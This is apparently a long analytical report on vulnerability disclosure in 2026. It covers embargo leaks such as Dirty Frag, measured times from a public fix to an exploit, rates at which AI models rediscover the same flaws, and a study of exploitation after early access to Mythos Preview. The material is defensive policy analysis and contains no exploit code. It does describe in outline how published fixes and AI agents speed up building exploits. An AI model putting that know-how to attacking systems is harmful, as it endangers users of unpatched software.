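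Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to companies, has defended the wider process. Emily Fox's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process run by people who trust each other. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026), published a month later, gives the reasoning, which is that specialists still have to confirm each flaw, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. Researchers, maintainers, distributors and operators have to share that work.

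Red Hat complains that researchers told the Linux kernel's developers about Copy Fail, a flaw that became public in late April, but did not tell the companies that build systems on the kernel, so those companies could not prepare updates in advance. The complaint is reasonable, although Red Hat has a commercial interest in embargoes because they give distributors early notice.

Trust among defenders helps little if attackers find the flaw themselves. The case for more secrecy therefore depends on how much attackers learn from a fix and how quickly they learn it.

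### How a fix reveals the flaw

A large program can have millions of lines of code, and a fix may change only a few of them. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the mistake was. If the new code rejects an oversized input, the old code probably accepted it. An attacker still has to work out whether an outsider can reach that code and what an attack would achieve, but no longer has to search the whole program.

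The same comparison is possible when the source code is secret. Jericho (2026) notes in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that many people examine patches for Apple and Microsoft products with tools that get better every year.

PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, doubts that developers can still hide a fix among unrelated changes, because language models can read code without fatigue and are increasingly good at picking out the changes that matter. The short, clean fix that reviewers prefer also gives an attacker the most precise description of the flaw.

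A fix can also be public long before most users can install it. Developers often correct the main development version first and copy the fix to older releases later. Roi Nisimi looked for security fixes that had reached a project's main version but not a released one. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says this kind of search used to be very hard and is now very easy.

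### Measured times from clue to exploit

Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to turn a set of security fixes for React, a widely used web framework, into an attack. This took him about 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, while experienced people used to need days. Anand attacked only a test application on his own machine, and the exploit could knock it offline but not take it over. He also had more than ten years' experience and had read React's public explanation of the fixes. The test shows how fast a skilled person can work on one fairly simple problem, but not what a novice could do.

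Anand concluded that the 90-day disclosure window was dead, partly because ten other people had already reported a different flaw he found. But the React test started from a published fix, so it shows only that users have little time to update after a release. It doesn't show whether anyone would have found the flaws before the release.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, had a similar experience in August. Someone had used Claude to find a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, and reported it privately. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit* (2026), he describes quietly posting a proposed fix in public so that more people could check it. Within about ten minutes, his own web server was receiving requests that matched the flaw. The fixed version would normally have been released within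 a week or two.

The timing suggests somebody was automatically watching public code for security fixes. However, attackers constantly scan websites for this common type of mistake, and Madhavapeddy does not say how many similar requests came before the fix. The evidence comes from one server, and the requests were probes rather than successful break-ins.

Madhavapeddy also tested what an AI agent could do with a generous hint. He pointed a DeepSeek model at the affected code and told it what kind of problem to look for. The model found several related flaws, and his agent built a working exploit for a local server in under a minute.

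The table lists these times alongside others from 2026. Madhavapeddy cites the figures for marimo, a programming notebook, and Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

| Software | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| cohttp | Proposed fix becomes public | Matching probes reach one server | About 10 minutes |
| React | Anand begins reading the fix | Exploit works on a test application | About 30 minutes |
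| WordPress | Maintainers release the fix | First probing | Same day |
| marimo | Maintainers publish a warning | First attempted attack | 9 hours |
| Langflow | Maintainers publish a warning | First attempted attack | 20 hours |

These cases show that some attackers can start well before most users have updated. Even with forced updates, many organisations still had a vulnerable copy of WordPress a day later. The cases attracted attention because they were fast, so they do not show how soon attacks typically start.

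Madhavapeddy also cites a broader figure from Google's *M-Trends* report. The mean time to exploit has fallen from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days, so on average exploitation now starts a week before the patch. This is weak evidence about how quickly attackers learn from fixes. The average includes zero-day attacks, and a few that began months before a fix could pull it below zero even if most attackers waited for the patch. Where attackers already knew about the flaw, a longer embargo would have given them more time to exploit it.

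### Dirty Frag

Dirty Frag, the Linux case Kaufman used to argue for shorter embargoes, shows what can happen when developers publish a fix but try to keep its meaning secret.

Hyunwoo Kim found two flaws in different parts of the Linux kernel that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine on most versions of Linux. According to The Record, Kim reported the problem privately on 30 April. A message quoted in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) dates the public fix for one of the flaws to 5 May. On 7 May Kim sent the details to a closed list of Linux distributors, under an embargo that was to last until 12 May.

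The embargo failed the same day. Brad Spengler, who often points out unannounced security fixes, had publicly linked the 5 May change to the same type of flaw as Copy Fail. A developer known as _SiCk read the change, worked out how to exploit the flaw and published the result. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) wrote that he had no contact with anyone in the embargo and did not know it existed. He told iTnews that he had not used AI (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*).

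_SiCk started from the fix and credited Kim and Kuan-Ting Chen with finding the flaw, although the iTnews headline and The Decoder's account present the exploit as independent discovery. Chen's separate report to the maintainers is a better example of rediscovery. _SiCk's exploit shows that an embargo offers little protection once the fix is public. AI weakens that protection further because it can do the reading that Spengler and _SiCk did by hand, as Kaufman's small test on the same change suggested.

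At the maintainers' request, Kim published a full account with a working exploit. This is common practice once an embargo has failed. Red Hat, for example, discloses immediately after a leak so that customers know about the risk. But unlike _SiCk's account, Kim's included the second flaw, which had no fix. Users could now protect themselves by switching off the affected features, but attackers had another way in. Publishing only the part that had already leaked might have been safer, if the second flaw could have stayed secret for a few more days.

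It is unclear how much harm followed. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had confirmed attacks within 24 hours, but Microsoft's own statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), described only limited activity that might involve either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

Kim found that the fix had accidentally opened another flaw, later called Fragnesia, which remained for about nine days. More private testing might have caught the mistake, although public review did not catch it quickly.

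### Finding a flaw with and without a clue

Unaided rediscovery means finding a flaw by searching a program without any hint that the flaw is there. Prompted rediscovery starts from a clue, such as a fix, an announcement or a rumour. AI makes both easier, but they have opposite implications for secrecy. Withholding the clue protects users if people can't find the flaw without it, although the maintainer should not rely on an embargo if attackers can easily find the flaw unaided.

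In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, which Madhavapeddy cites, an agent using GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 known vulnerabilities. It succeeded with 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE description and one (7%) when it did not. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the 7% does not indicate what attackers can find unaided today.

The security company Aisle later gave small open-weight models the code containing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All eight models detected a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Jericho treats this as a sign that anyone willing to spend time and money could find such flaws, but acknowledges that Aisle took a shortcut by selecting the code in advance. The result is good evidence that models can cheaply rediscover a flaw when given the relevant code, but it does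 not show that a small model would find the same flaw in an entire operating system.

The benefit of secrecy depends on how much faster attackers can exploit a flaw after seeing its fix than they can find it unaided. Suppose a maintainer needs 12 days to release a fix and every outsider who finds the flaw is hostile. If outsiders find a third of flaws unaided within 90 days, keeping the fix private until release leaves users exposed for about 0.3 days on average. If the fix becomes visible on day 5, and attackers can then exploit half of such flaws within a day, the average rises to about 5.7 days. But if attackers could find half of all flaws unaided within a day, users would be exposed for about 10.6 days on average whether or not the fix leaked.

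It can be hard to tell which kind of rediscovery has occurred. In a discussion of Dirty Frag variants in Openwall's *Linux kernel* (2026), security researcher Solar Designer suspected that one apparent rediscovery by a group called V12 came from a public post that already included an exploit. He had asked V12 about this but received no reply. Chen's report is also a borderline case because it came so soon after Copy Fail.

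Maintainers who test whether a public model finds a flaw unaided could run the model again with the proposed fix to see how much the fix helps. If the model finds the flaw only with the fix, they have a good reason to keep the fix private until release.

Madhavapeddy, by contrast, concluded from his own experience that embargoes no longer give maintainers extra time. But his evidence is mostly about clues to a vulnerability, and he had posted the proposed fix publicly before the release. That evidence supports keeping fixes more secret, if that is possible. He doubts it is, because a question on a mailing list or a stray code change can alert someone else's AI agent.

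### Why embargoes leak

Jericho estimates that a couple of dozen people at a single company, including developers, managers and lawyers, may see a vulnerability report. Any participating company can also end the embargo by mistake. In 2023 Phoenix Technologies published its advice on the LogoFAIL flaws eight days early. One vendor broke the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws, by quietly publishing a fix.

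These failures continued in 2026. In October, someone accidentally leaked six Linux kernel flaws to a public list, according to ADSLZone's *Linux ha caído* (2026). One had a working exploit and no merged fix, according to Mascellino's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (2026). An embargo on PHP flaws also broke that month.

Some companies deliberately publish before a patch is available. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) complains that a security firm published details about six hours before the vendor's patch. Space Rogue's employer, Semgrep, had used its advance notice to add protections to its product and prepare warnings for customers. Early notice can help users, but it also gives competing firms news they can benefit from publishing first.

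The risk of a leak grows with the number of members and the length of the embargo. If each of 50 organisations has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a flaw each day, the chance of a leak is about 50% over 14 days and 14% over three days. This favours a small group and a short wait, which is compatible with Bagnall's case for releasing fixes together. But large groups may become harder to avoid. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects more disclosures involving many parties as people use AI to examine the same foundational code.

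Projects can also reserve embargoes for the most serious flaws. In October, cURL began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) supported the change because projects were overwhelmed by reports. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, received more than 40 security reports in one month, after about 20 in the project's first ten years. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), he added that GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days. He releases fixes without waiting for the number, so the flaws don't stay secret for weeks longer.

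### Where simultaneous release can work

Simultaneous release is easiest when one organisation controls both the software and its updates. The operator of an online service can repair its own servers before announcing anything. Google can send Chrome fixes directly to users, and WordPress can force an update onto many sites.

Secrecy before a fix can also work for common desktop programs that Linux distributors update automatically. Bagnall gives cURL and the document viewer Evince as examples. The distributors can prepare their packages privately and release them on the same day.

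Upgrading OpenStack is harder, and some engineers seem to spend all their time planning for it. With a common release date, every operator can get the fix at the same time, but some may not install it that day. These operators may need temporary protections while they prepare, and sometimes early notice, even though sharing details early risks a leak.

Madhavapeddy cannot push updates to everyone who uses cohttp, because other developers build the library into their own programs. A simultaneous release would require those developers to have new versions ready too, and cohttp's maintainers may not know who they all are.

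Jericho thinks a fully coordinated release is impossible for the Linux kernel because so many vendors use it. A small group could still prepare a fix privately and publish it when the main distributors are ready. The kernel's developers would have to give up some public review before release, and makers of other devices would still need time to catch up.

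## How often the same flaw is now found twice

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of rediscovery for 2025 or 2026. The evidence comes from maintainers' accounts of duplicate reports, from separate large searches that found the same flaws, and from experiments in which several AI models examined the same code. Maintainers say duplicates are common, yet models in the experiments often found different flaws. Both can be true, because a flaw that any one searcher would probably miss may still be found when dozens of people search.

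### Duplicate reports

The closest thing to a rate comes from Samba, where Bagnall estimated in May 2026 that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once. Bagnall gave no count or time span, so the 90 days in the earlier calculations' fast rate, a third of flaws within 90 days, is an assumption. The true rate would be three times as high if the duplicates usually arrived within 30 days, and about a quarter as high if they took a year.

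In early 2026, the Linux kernel's security team began receiving duplicate bug reports every day, which Willy Tarreau said had never happened before (quoted in Willison, 2026). At five to ten reports a day, one daily duplicate would be 10% to 20% of the total. According to iTnews, Greg Kroah-Hartman said different groups sent the same bug within the few days it took to merge a fix. If one bug in ten were reported again within five days, and that rate stayed constant, 85% would be reported again within 90 days. The real figure is probably lower, because the bugs that are easiest to find are reported again first.

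Lang reported something similar at Red Hat, but gave no number: several independent groups using language models had sent in the same flaw during its embargo. Daniel Stenberg also sees duplicates at cURL, and in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) he links them to several people running the same tools.

In the most extreme case, Himanshu Anand told a company in late April that its website accepted payment confirmations without checking that they were genuine, so a customer could get a $5,000 item for free. He was the eleventh person to report the flaw in about six weeks. This shows how quickly people can converge on an easy and valuable target, but it doesn't show how often the average flaw is found twice.

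ROI AI is the main dissenter. It sent about a dozen flaws to one major project and was not told that any was a duplicate. If others had reported a third of such flaws, the chance of 12 in a row without a duplicate would be less than 1%. If others had reported 10% of them, the chance would be 28%. The company's experience therefore suggests a lower rate at that project than at Samba, provided that the project's maintainers would have noticed and mentioned a duplicate.

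Bug-bounty platforms should have the best data, but none appears to have published a comparable rate for these two years. *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, which Pearson and Russchen wrote for the platform HackerOne, says that many incoming reports repeat issues a company has already logged or fixed. Even an exact count of these repeats would be hard to interpret, because someone who reports a flaw after its fix may have learned about it from the fix.

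### Collisions between large searches

Anthropic's public ledger marked only two of its 2,736 entries as duplicates when Garrity examined it in September. That count can't be used to estimate rediscovery, because many flaws that others had already reported never reach the ledger. The 18 findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them are more informative. They make up about 9% of the 202 entries that Garrity counted as fixed, if all 18 are among those entries. They make up 0.8% of the roughly 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, but most of those findings were still private, so outsiders could not check them.

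The 9% is probably too high, because findings that already have a fix can be published sooner than those still waiting for one. Maintainers may also have removed some of the flaws by accident while rewriting code. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) describes one clear collision, in which Aisle found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

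OpenAI says its Codex tool flagged patterns matching four of six flaws in dnsmasq, a small program that handles internet addresses on local networks, before those flaws received CVE numbers and fixes (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release*, 2026). With only six flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the overlap rate runs from about 30% to 90%. OpenAI also chose the example, and flagging a matching pattern may not amount to identifying the flaw.

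The cPanel case shows how counts of duplicate reports can miss a collision. *New Age of Collisions* (Searchlight Cyber, 2026) says Searchlight Cyber had a working login bypass by 4 April, while the earliest signs of attackers using the same flaw date from February. During April, cPanel received two separate reports of a possible login flaw. It could not reproduce the first and confirmed the flaw only after the second. A duplicate count would have left out the attackers, and a project that discarded the first report as invalid would have recorded only one finder.

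The hacking contest Pwn2Own provides a firmer total against which to count duplicates. Researchers attack popular products on stage for prize money, and the organisers call an attack a collision if it uses a flaw that the vendor or an earlier contestant already knew about. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists three collisions among 16 working attacks on the first day of the May contest. Over all three days, ten of the 36 working attacks were collisions, or 28%. Trend Micro, which runs the contest, found that most teams had used AI agents.

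This figure may also be too low, because teams can withdraw when a fix breaks their attack. Two days before the contest, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had helped find, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. Some or all of those teams may have withdrawn because they relied on the same flaw, though they could have had other reasons. But many entries used several flaws, which gave them more chances to collide, so the share of individual flaws that collided would be lower than 28%.

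The table lists these figures, and its last column gives the main reason each may misstate the chance that someone else will find a typical flaw.

| Source | Known to more than one party | Time span | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagnall, Samba | Maybe a third of valid security bugs | Not given | Rough estimate from one project |
| Tarreau, Linux kernel | Duplicates daily among 5–10 reports | A few days | Too high for less popular software |
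| Lang, Red Hat | Several flaws, no share given | During embargoes | Duplicates are easier to remember than their absence |
| Anand, company website | One flaw, 11 reporters | About six weeks | Far too high, because it is a striking single case |
| ROI AI, one major project | None of about 12 | Not given | Too low if maintainers did not mention duplicates |
| Garrity, Anthropic's ledger | 18 of perhaps 202 fixed findings | Not given | Probably too high, because flaws with fixes appear sooner |
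| SiliconANGLE, dnsmasq | 4 of 6 | Not given | Too high if OpenAI chose a favourable example |
| Childs, Pwn2Own | 10 of 36 working attacks | Varies by entry | Withdrawals lower it, attacks using several flaws raise it |

### Why the 2017 estimates are a poor baseline

The difference between Samba's third and RAND's 5.76% a year doesn't measure the effect of AI, because the two figures cover different kinds of bugs. RAND's figure comes from exploits that a skilled group kept secret, and many of the flaws behind them may have been hard to find. Bagnall was talking about bugs that somebody had already reported, including any that an outsider could find with a chatbot.

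The Harvard study's 12.7% is a closer comparison because it also counts duplicate reports, but the comparison still depends on how long a project takes to fix its flaws. If others find flaws at the fast rate, a project that fixes each one in 30 days will see duplicates for 13% of them, and a project that takes 90 days will see duplicates for 33%. AI-generated reports have overloaded many maintainers, so some of the apparent rise in rediscovery may come from slower repairs. Slower repairs cannot fully explain the rise for the Linux kernel, where duplicates arrive within days.

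The 2026 figures are more useful for planning an embargo on a flaw that AI found in popular software than for estimating how long an intelligence agency could keep a carefully chosen flaw secret, which none of them measures.

### When different models search the same code

In November 2026 the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on the same versions of three widely used open-source projects. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models produced 121 potential issues after Echo removed repeats and false alarms. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

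The low overlap between models understates the risk of keeping a flaw secret. The three models made 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it. In 43 cases, or 30%, at least one of the other two models had found the same issue. The average chance that any one other model had found it was 16%. If more searchers each had an independent 16% chance, at least one of five would find a given issue 58% of the time, and at least one of ten would find it 83% of the time. These last two figures are too high, because an issue that several searchers have missed is probably a hard one. Even so, models that seldom find the same issues can produce many duplicates when many people use them.

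Some of Echo's 121 issues were probably not real flaws. The models rated 55 of them high or critical, but automated testing confirmed high severity for only 31 of those. False alarms make models look more different than they are, because each model tends to make its own mistakes. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) covers a report by the vendor Contrast Security in which AI code-security tools agreed on only 5% of findings, and false alarms may also help explain that result.

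In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran the same models five times on the same small JavaScript programs. Of the 158 known flaws that the models found, 134 (85%) turned up in all five runs. Of the models' other reports, only 14% turned up in all five, and about half appeared just once. Bagnall saw the same pattern at Samba, where the invalid reports were all wrong in different ways. A duplicate is therefore some evidence that a flaw is real, which supports ROI AI's suggestion that maintainers use duplicates to decide what to fix first.

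### Shared models, methods and targets

People who use the same model are likely to find the same flaws more often than people who use different models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents with the same model and similar instructions often make the same choices, even when they have many options. In one test, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their version of the code the same name. Thirty people who ask one model the same question may therefore search less widely than thirty working by hand.

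Changing the search method can reduce the overlap even when the model is the same. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source projects in two ways. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws. A team of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266, while processing about four times as much text. Only 12 flaws were found by both searches.

The team's larger search found 57% of the flaws that the separate agents found in their smaller search, while the agents found less than 5% of the team's. About half of the team's flaws were outside the core code that the agents had to examine. Within that code, the agents found about 9% of the team's flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in a quick search should therefore expect a better-funded rival with the same model to find it too. The organisation with the biggest search has more reason to think that any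 one competitor will miss the flaws it finds, although many small searches can together find more of them.

Shared targets probably matter at least as much as AI. Childs and the earlier daily results list ten collisions at Pwn2Own. Nine were among 23 attacks on AI products and NVIDIA software, and one was among 13 attacks on operating systems, browsers and business servers. Contestants used AI throughout the event, so AI alone does not explain the gap. The AI products were new and fashionable, and several teams attacked the same few programs. Vendors were probably also finding many easy flaws in these products before the contest.

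### Easy and hard flaws for AI

Aisle's *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of which flaws other models can find again. It used 95 published flaws that Aisle's AI system had found in eight open-source projects. Ten small or cheap models were given the vulnerable version of each project and pointed to the relevant files, without a description of the flaw. Each model made four passes, with and without a short security briefing about the code. A separate model counted a flaw as found only if the report identified the same faulty code, cause, conditions for attack and effect.

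The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, or 68%. With the briefing, 21 flaws were found by all ten models and 11 were found by none. Difficulty depended heavily on the programming language. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C, the language of much basic internet software. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C.

Repeated passes found more flaws, but fewer than they would have if every flaw were equally easy to find. On average, one pass found about 36% of the flaws. At that rate, four independent passes would find 83%, but the four passes found only 53% because the models kept finding the easy flaws and missing many of the hard ones. The earlier formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − r)^n, therefore overstates the benefit of repetition when r is an average over many flaws. Switching models helps somewhat, because different models miss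 different flaws. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes by the strongest model found 65 for $128.

These shares are likely to be higher than an outsider would achieve by searching whole programs. The models were pointed to the right files, a similar AI system had already found the flaws, and the training data may have included the published descriptions. But none was a frontier model, and a better one might have found more. The differences between flaws are more reliable than the overall share, because the same advantages applied to every flaw in the test.

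David and Gervais (2026), of University College London, chose harder flaws for *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the right files for six flaws that the paper links to Mythos Preview, and each model had three attempts at each flaw. The models found the intended flaw in six of the 54 attempts, five of them by GPT-5.5. All nine attempts at the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw failed.

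This is good evidence that models don't easily find the hardest flaws even when pointed at the right file, but weaker evidence that those flaws would stay secret. Each attempt allowed only 15 minutes for searching and 15 for checking. David and Gervais call one of the models Claude Opus 4.7, but the technical name they list for it has a date in May 2025, so it may have been a year old. Three attempts are also too few to show much about what a long search would find. A model with a 1% chance of success in each independent run would fail three times in a row 97% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed within a thousand runs.

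### What a flaw's age shows

It is easy to assume that a flaw which stayed hidden for 27 years is very hard to find. But the rate of rediscovery depends on both how many people search and how likely each search is to succeed. If s is the number of searches a year and r is the chance that each one finds the flaw, then

λ = s × r.

A flaw can survive for a long time because it is hard to find or because few people are looking, and its age alone doesn't show which. Suppose a flaw would take 27 years to find, on average, at the old level of searching. If people search a hundred times as much, the average falls to about three months, even if each search is no better than before.

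One of the Dirty Frag flaws suggests that a flaw can go unreported mainly because people aren't looking for it. The faulty code dates from January 2017, according to iTnews, but nobody reported it until Copy Fail drew attention to the same kind of mistake. Two people then reported it nine hours apart.

HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that the security industry believed flaws were sparse because its tools found them slowly. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched about 6,000 files in Firefox, which had been reviewed for decades, and the search led to 112 separate bug reports in two weeks. OpenAI's models have also found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, different from the 27-year-old one Anthropic found. Even carefully reviewed software evidently contained many old flaws that earlier searches had missed.

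Some old flaws are nonetheless hard to find, as the nine failed attempts on OpenBSD suggest. But a flaw may also go unfound for years because few people looked for it, so an agency or company should not treat age alone as evidence that a flaw will stay secret.

### A measurement that would settle it

A good experiment would give several separate teams the same frozen copies of real programs containing confirmed flaws that were still private, so that no model could have learned about them in training. Each team would choose its own models and instructions and search whole programs without being told which files to examine. The organisers would record how much computing each team had used when it found each flaw. Because the flaws would be real, the programs' maintainers would need to receive reports of them before the experiment began.

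The results should show each flaw's difficulty as well as the average. Simecek and colleagues use a simple model for this. If p is the chance that scanner i finds flaw j in one pass, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + θ_i − δ_j,

where α is a baseline, θ_i is the strength of the scanner and δ_j is the difficulty of the flaw. With enough teams and repeated passes, a maintainer could compare a newly reported flaw with others of similar difficulty and set its embargo accordingly.

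The same experiment would help show whether searching eventually uses up the supply of flaws, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, describes as an open question. When two independent searches find A and B flaws with C in common, a rough estimate of the total is A × B/C. For the core code that Anthropic searched in two ways, that gives about 230 flaws, and the searches had found about 140 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easy flaws. Repeating the estimate every few months, while maintainers fixed what the teams found, would show whether the supply was shrinking.

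Anthropic could get a useful answer sooner from its backlog of about 4,100 confirmed but unsent findings. It could remove those that others had already reported, then count how many of the rest someone else reported or fixed within 90 days. If all 4,100 were eligible, the expected count would be about 60 at RAND's slow rate and nearly 1,400 at the fast rate. Anthropic would not need to delay any reports, because it could stop tracking each flaw when it told the maintainer. The fingerprints in its public ledger could help outsiders check that it already knew of the flaws when the count began. The count would still leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret.

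## Whether attackers find and use the flaws that AI finds

Rediscovering a flaw harms users only if the second finder attacks them or passes the flaw to someone who will. Duplicate reports are poor evidence of how often that happens.

Some attackers seem to use AI to look for flaws. On 11 May 2026 Google described a criminal group whose exploit could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Google's "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the group find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained an invented severity score and other signs of AI use, which are good evidence that AI wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

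The group planned a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the exploit first, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. Google had to tell the vendor about the flaw, so the flaw was probably not under an embargo at the time. The cPanel login flaw is a clearer case of attackers and researchers finding the same bug, though nobody has shown that those attackers used AI.

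*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November, Google was seeing both state-backed and criminal groups use AI in real intrusions, including systems of several cooperating agents. So there are attackers who use AI to find flaws, but a few cases aren't enough to tell how common they are.

### Firms with early access to Mythos Preview

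Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, made the most careful count, using the launch of Project Glasswing as a natural experiment. Thirteen large American firms got early access to Mythos Preview: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models, over the six months before and after the launch.

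The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the Chinese firms from the change at the Glasswing firms. This removes lasting differences between the two groups and any trend they share. It assumes that without Glasswing, disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups.

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month over an average of 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The extra flaws were probably new discoveries, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22. A backlog of old reports would have had longer waits.

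To check the result, Mosk repeated the analysis with a pretend launch date a year earlier and found no effect. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm still gave a large increase. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison barely changed the result, since they contributed only ten flaws. China's reporting rule dates from 2021, and Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure had tightened around the launch.

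However, the size of the increase depends on the comparison. Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle and Intel, the increase was only about 40% and less certain. That comparison had to stop in May because some of those firms may have gained access after that. Allowing for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, reduces the 120% increase to about 63%.

Outside researchers who report flaws instead of exploiting them also changed where they looked. After the launch, an outside researcher who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it, and more in other companies' products. The drop may partly continue an earlier decline. Newcomers more than offset it, and outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, so the firms' own searches had left many flaws for others to find.

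### A smaller share, but not fewer attacks

To measure attacks, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws known to be exploited, one from the US agency CISA and a larger one from VulnCheck. The study checks whether evidence of an attack appeared within a fixed time after each flaw became public, so that recent flaws get the same amount of time as older ones. It counts a flaw as a zero-day if that evidence appeared on or before the day the flaw became public.

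The table shows the change, relative to each comparison group, in the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited. An asterisk marks changes too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| When attackers exploited the flaw | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month of publication | Down 0.92 points from 1.42% | Down 0.61 points from 1.64%* |
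| Within three months | Down 0.78 points from 1.73%* | Down 1.24 points from 1.89% |
| By the day of publication | Down 0.85 points from 1.20% | Down 0.87 points from 1.42% |

The last row shows a fall of about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to the others. But the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The fall therefore does not establish that defenders found most of the zero-days before attackers could use them.

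Mosk calls this dilution. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, or 1.4%. If the firms then publish 2,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.64%. That drop of about 0.8 percentage points is close to the 0.92 that Mosk measured. A zero-day often becomes public because someone notices an attack, whereas a flaw found by scanning code usually has no known attack. Adding many flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

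If defenders were finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should eventually fall too. Mosk thinks it is too early to tell. Before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in these months. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see.

The extra flaws seemed to pose some risk. The number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. A widely used system for predicting whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days rated the new flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. If so, the result may not last once AI lets them handle more flaws.

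### How firm Mosk's result is

Exploitation is rare, so the estimates are based on few cases. In the window used for the Chinese comparison, attackers exploited 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws and only eight of the Chinese firms' within three months of publication. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for Glasswing products. Mosk describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established".

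The finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change comes from the large non-Chinese comparison, which includes only two months after the launch. Mosk concludes that the data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. For all exploitation within three months, the published standard errors give a 95% range from about 68% fewer exploited flaws to 38% more. The range is wider for flaws that attackers first exploited after publication, from 78% fewer to almost three times as many. This second estimate is the more important one, because that group would grow if disclosures were giving attackers ideas.

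The pattern is similar in CISA's catalogue alone, so the result is less likely to depend on one company's records. But both catalogues date an attack from when it became publicly known, not from when it began, and the Glasswing firms' own security teams detect some of the attacks.

Attackers also did not have Mythos Preview during the study. Only a small group of defenders had it, and it was better than the models everyone else had, so the results can't show what happens once attackers have a comparable model.

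### AI-found flaws in VulnCheck's records

Another approach is to track flaws that finders have publicly credited to AI. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) combined a University of California, Berkeley list of such flaws with his own list of those credited to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. They had exploited one of the 126 published CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic's findings.

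Garrity notes that 1.3% is close to the overall rate of 1.4%, and concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be attacked than others. The 1.3% is based on only 14 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.7% to 2.2%.

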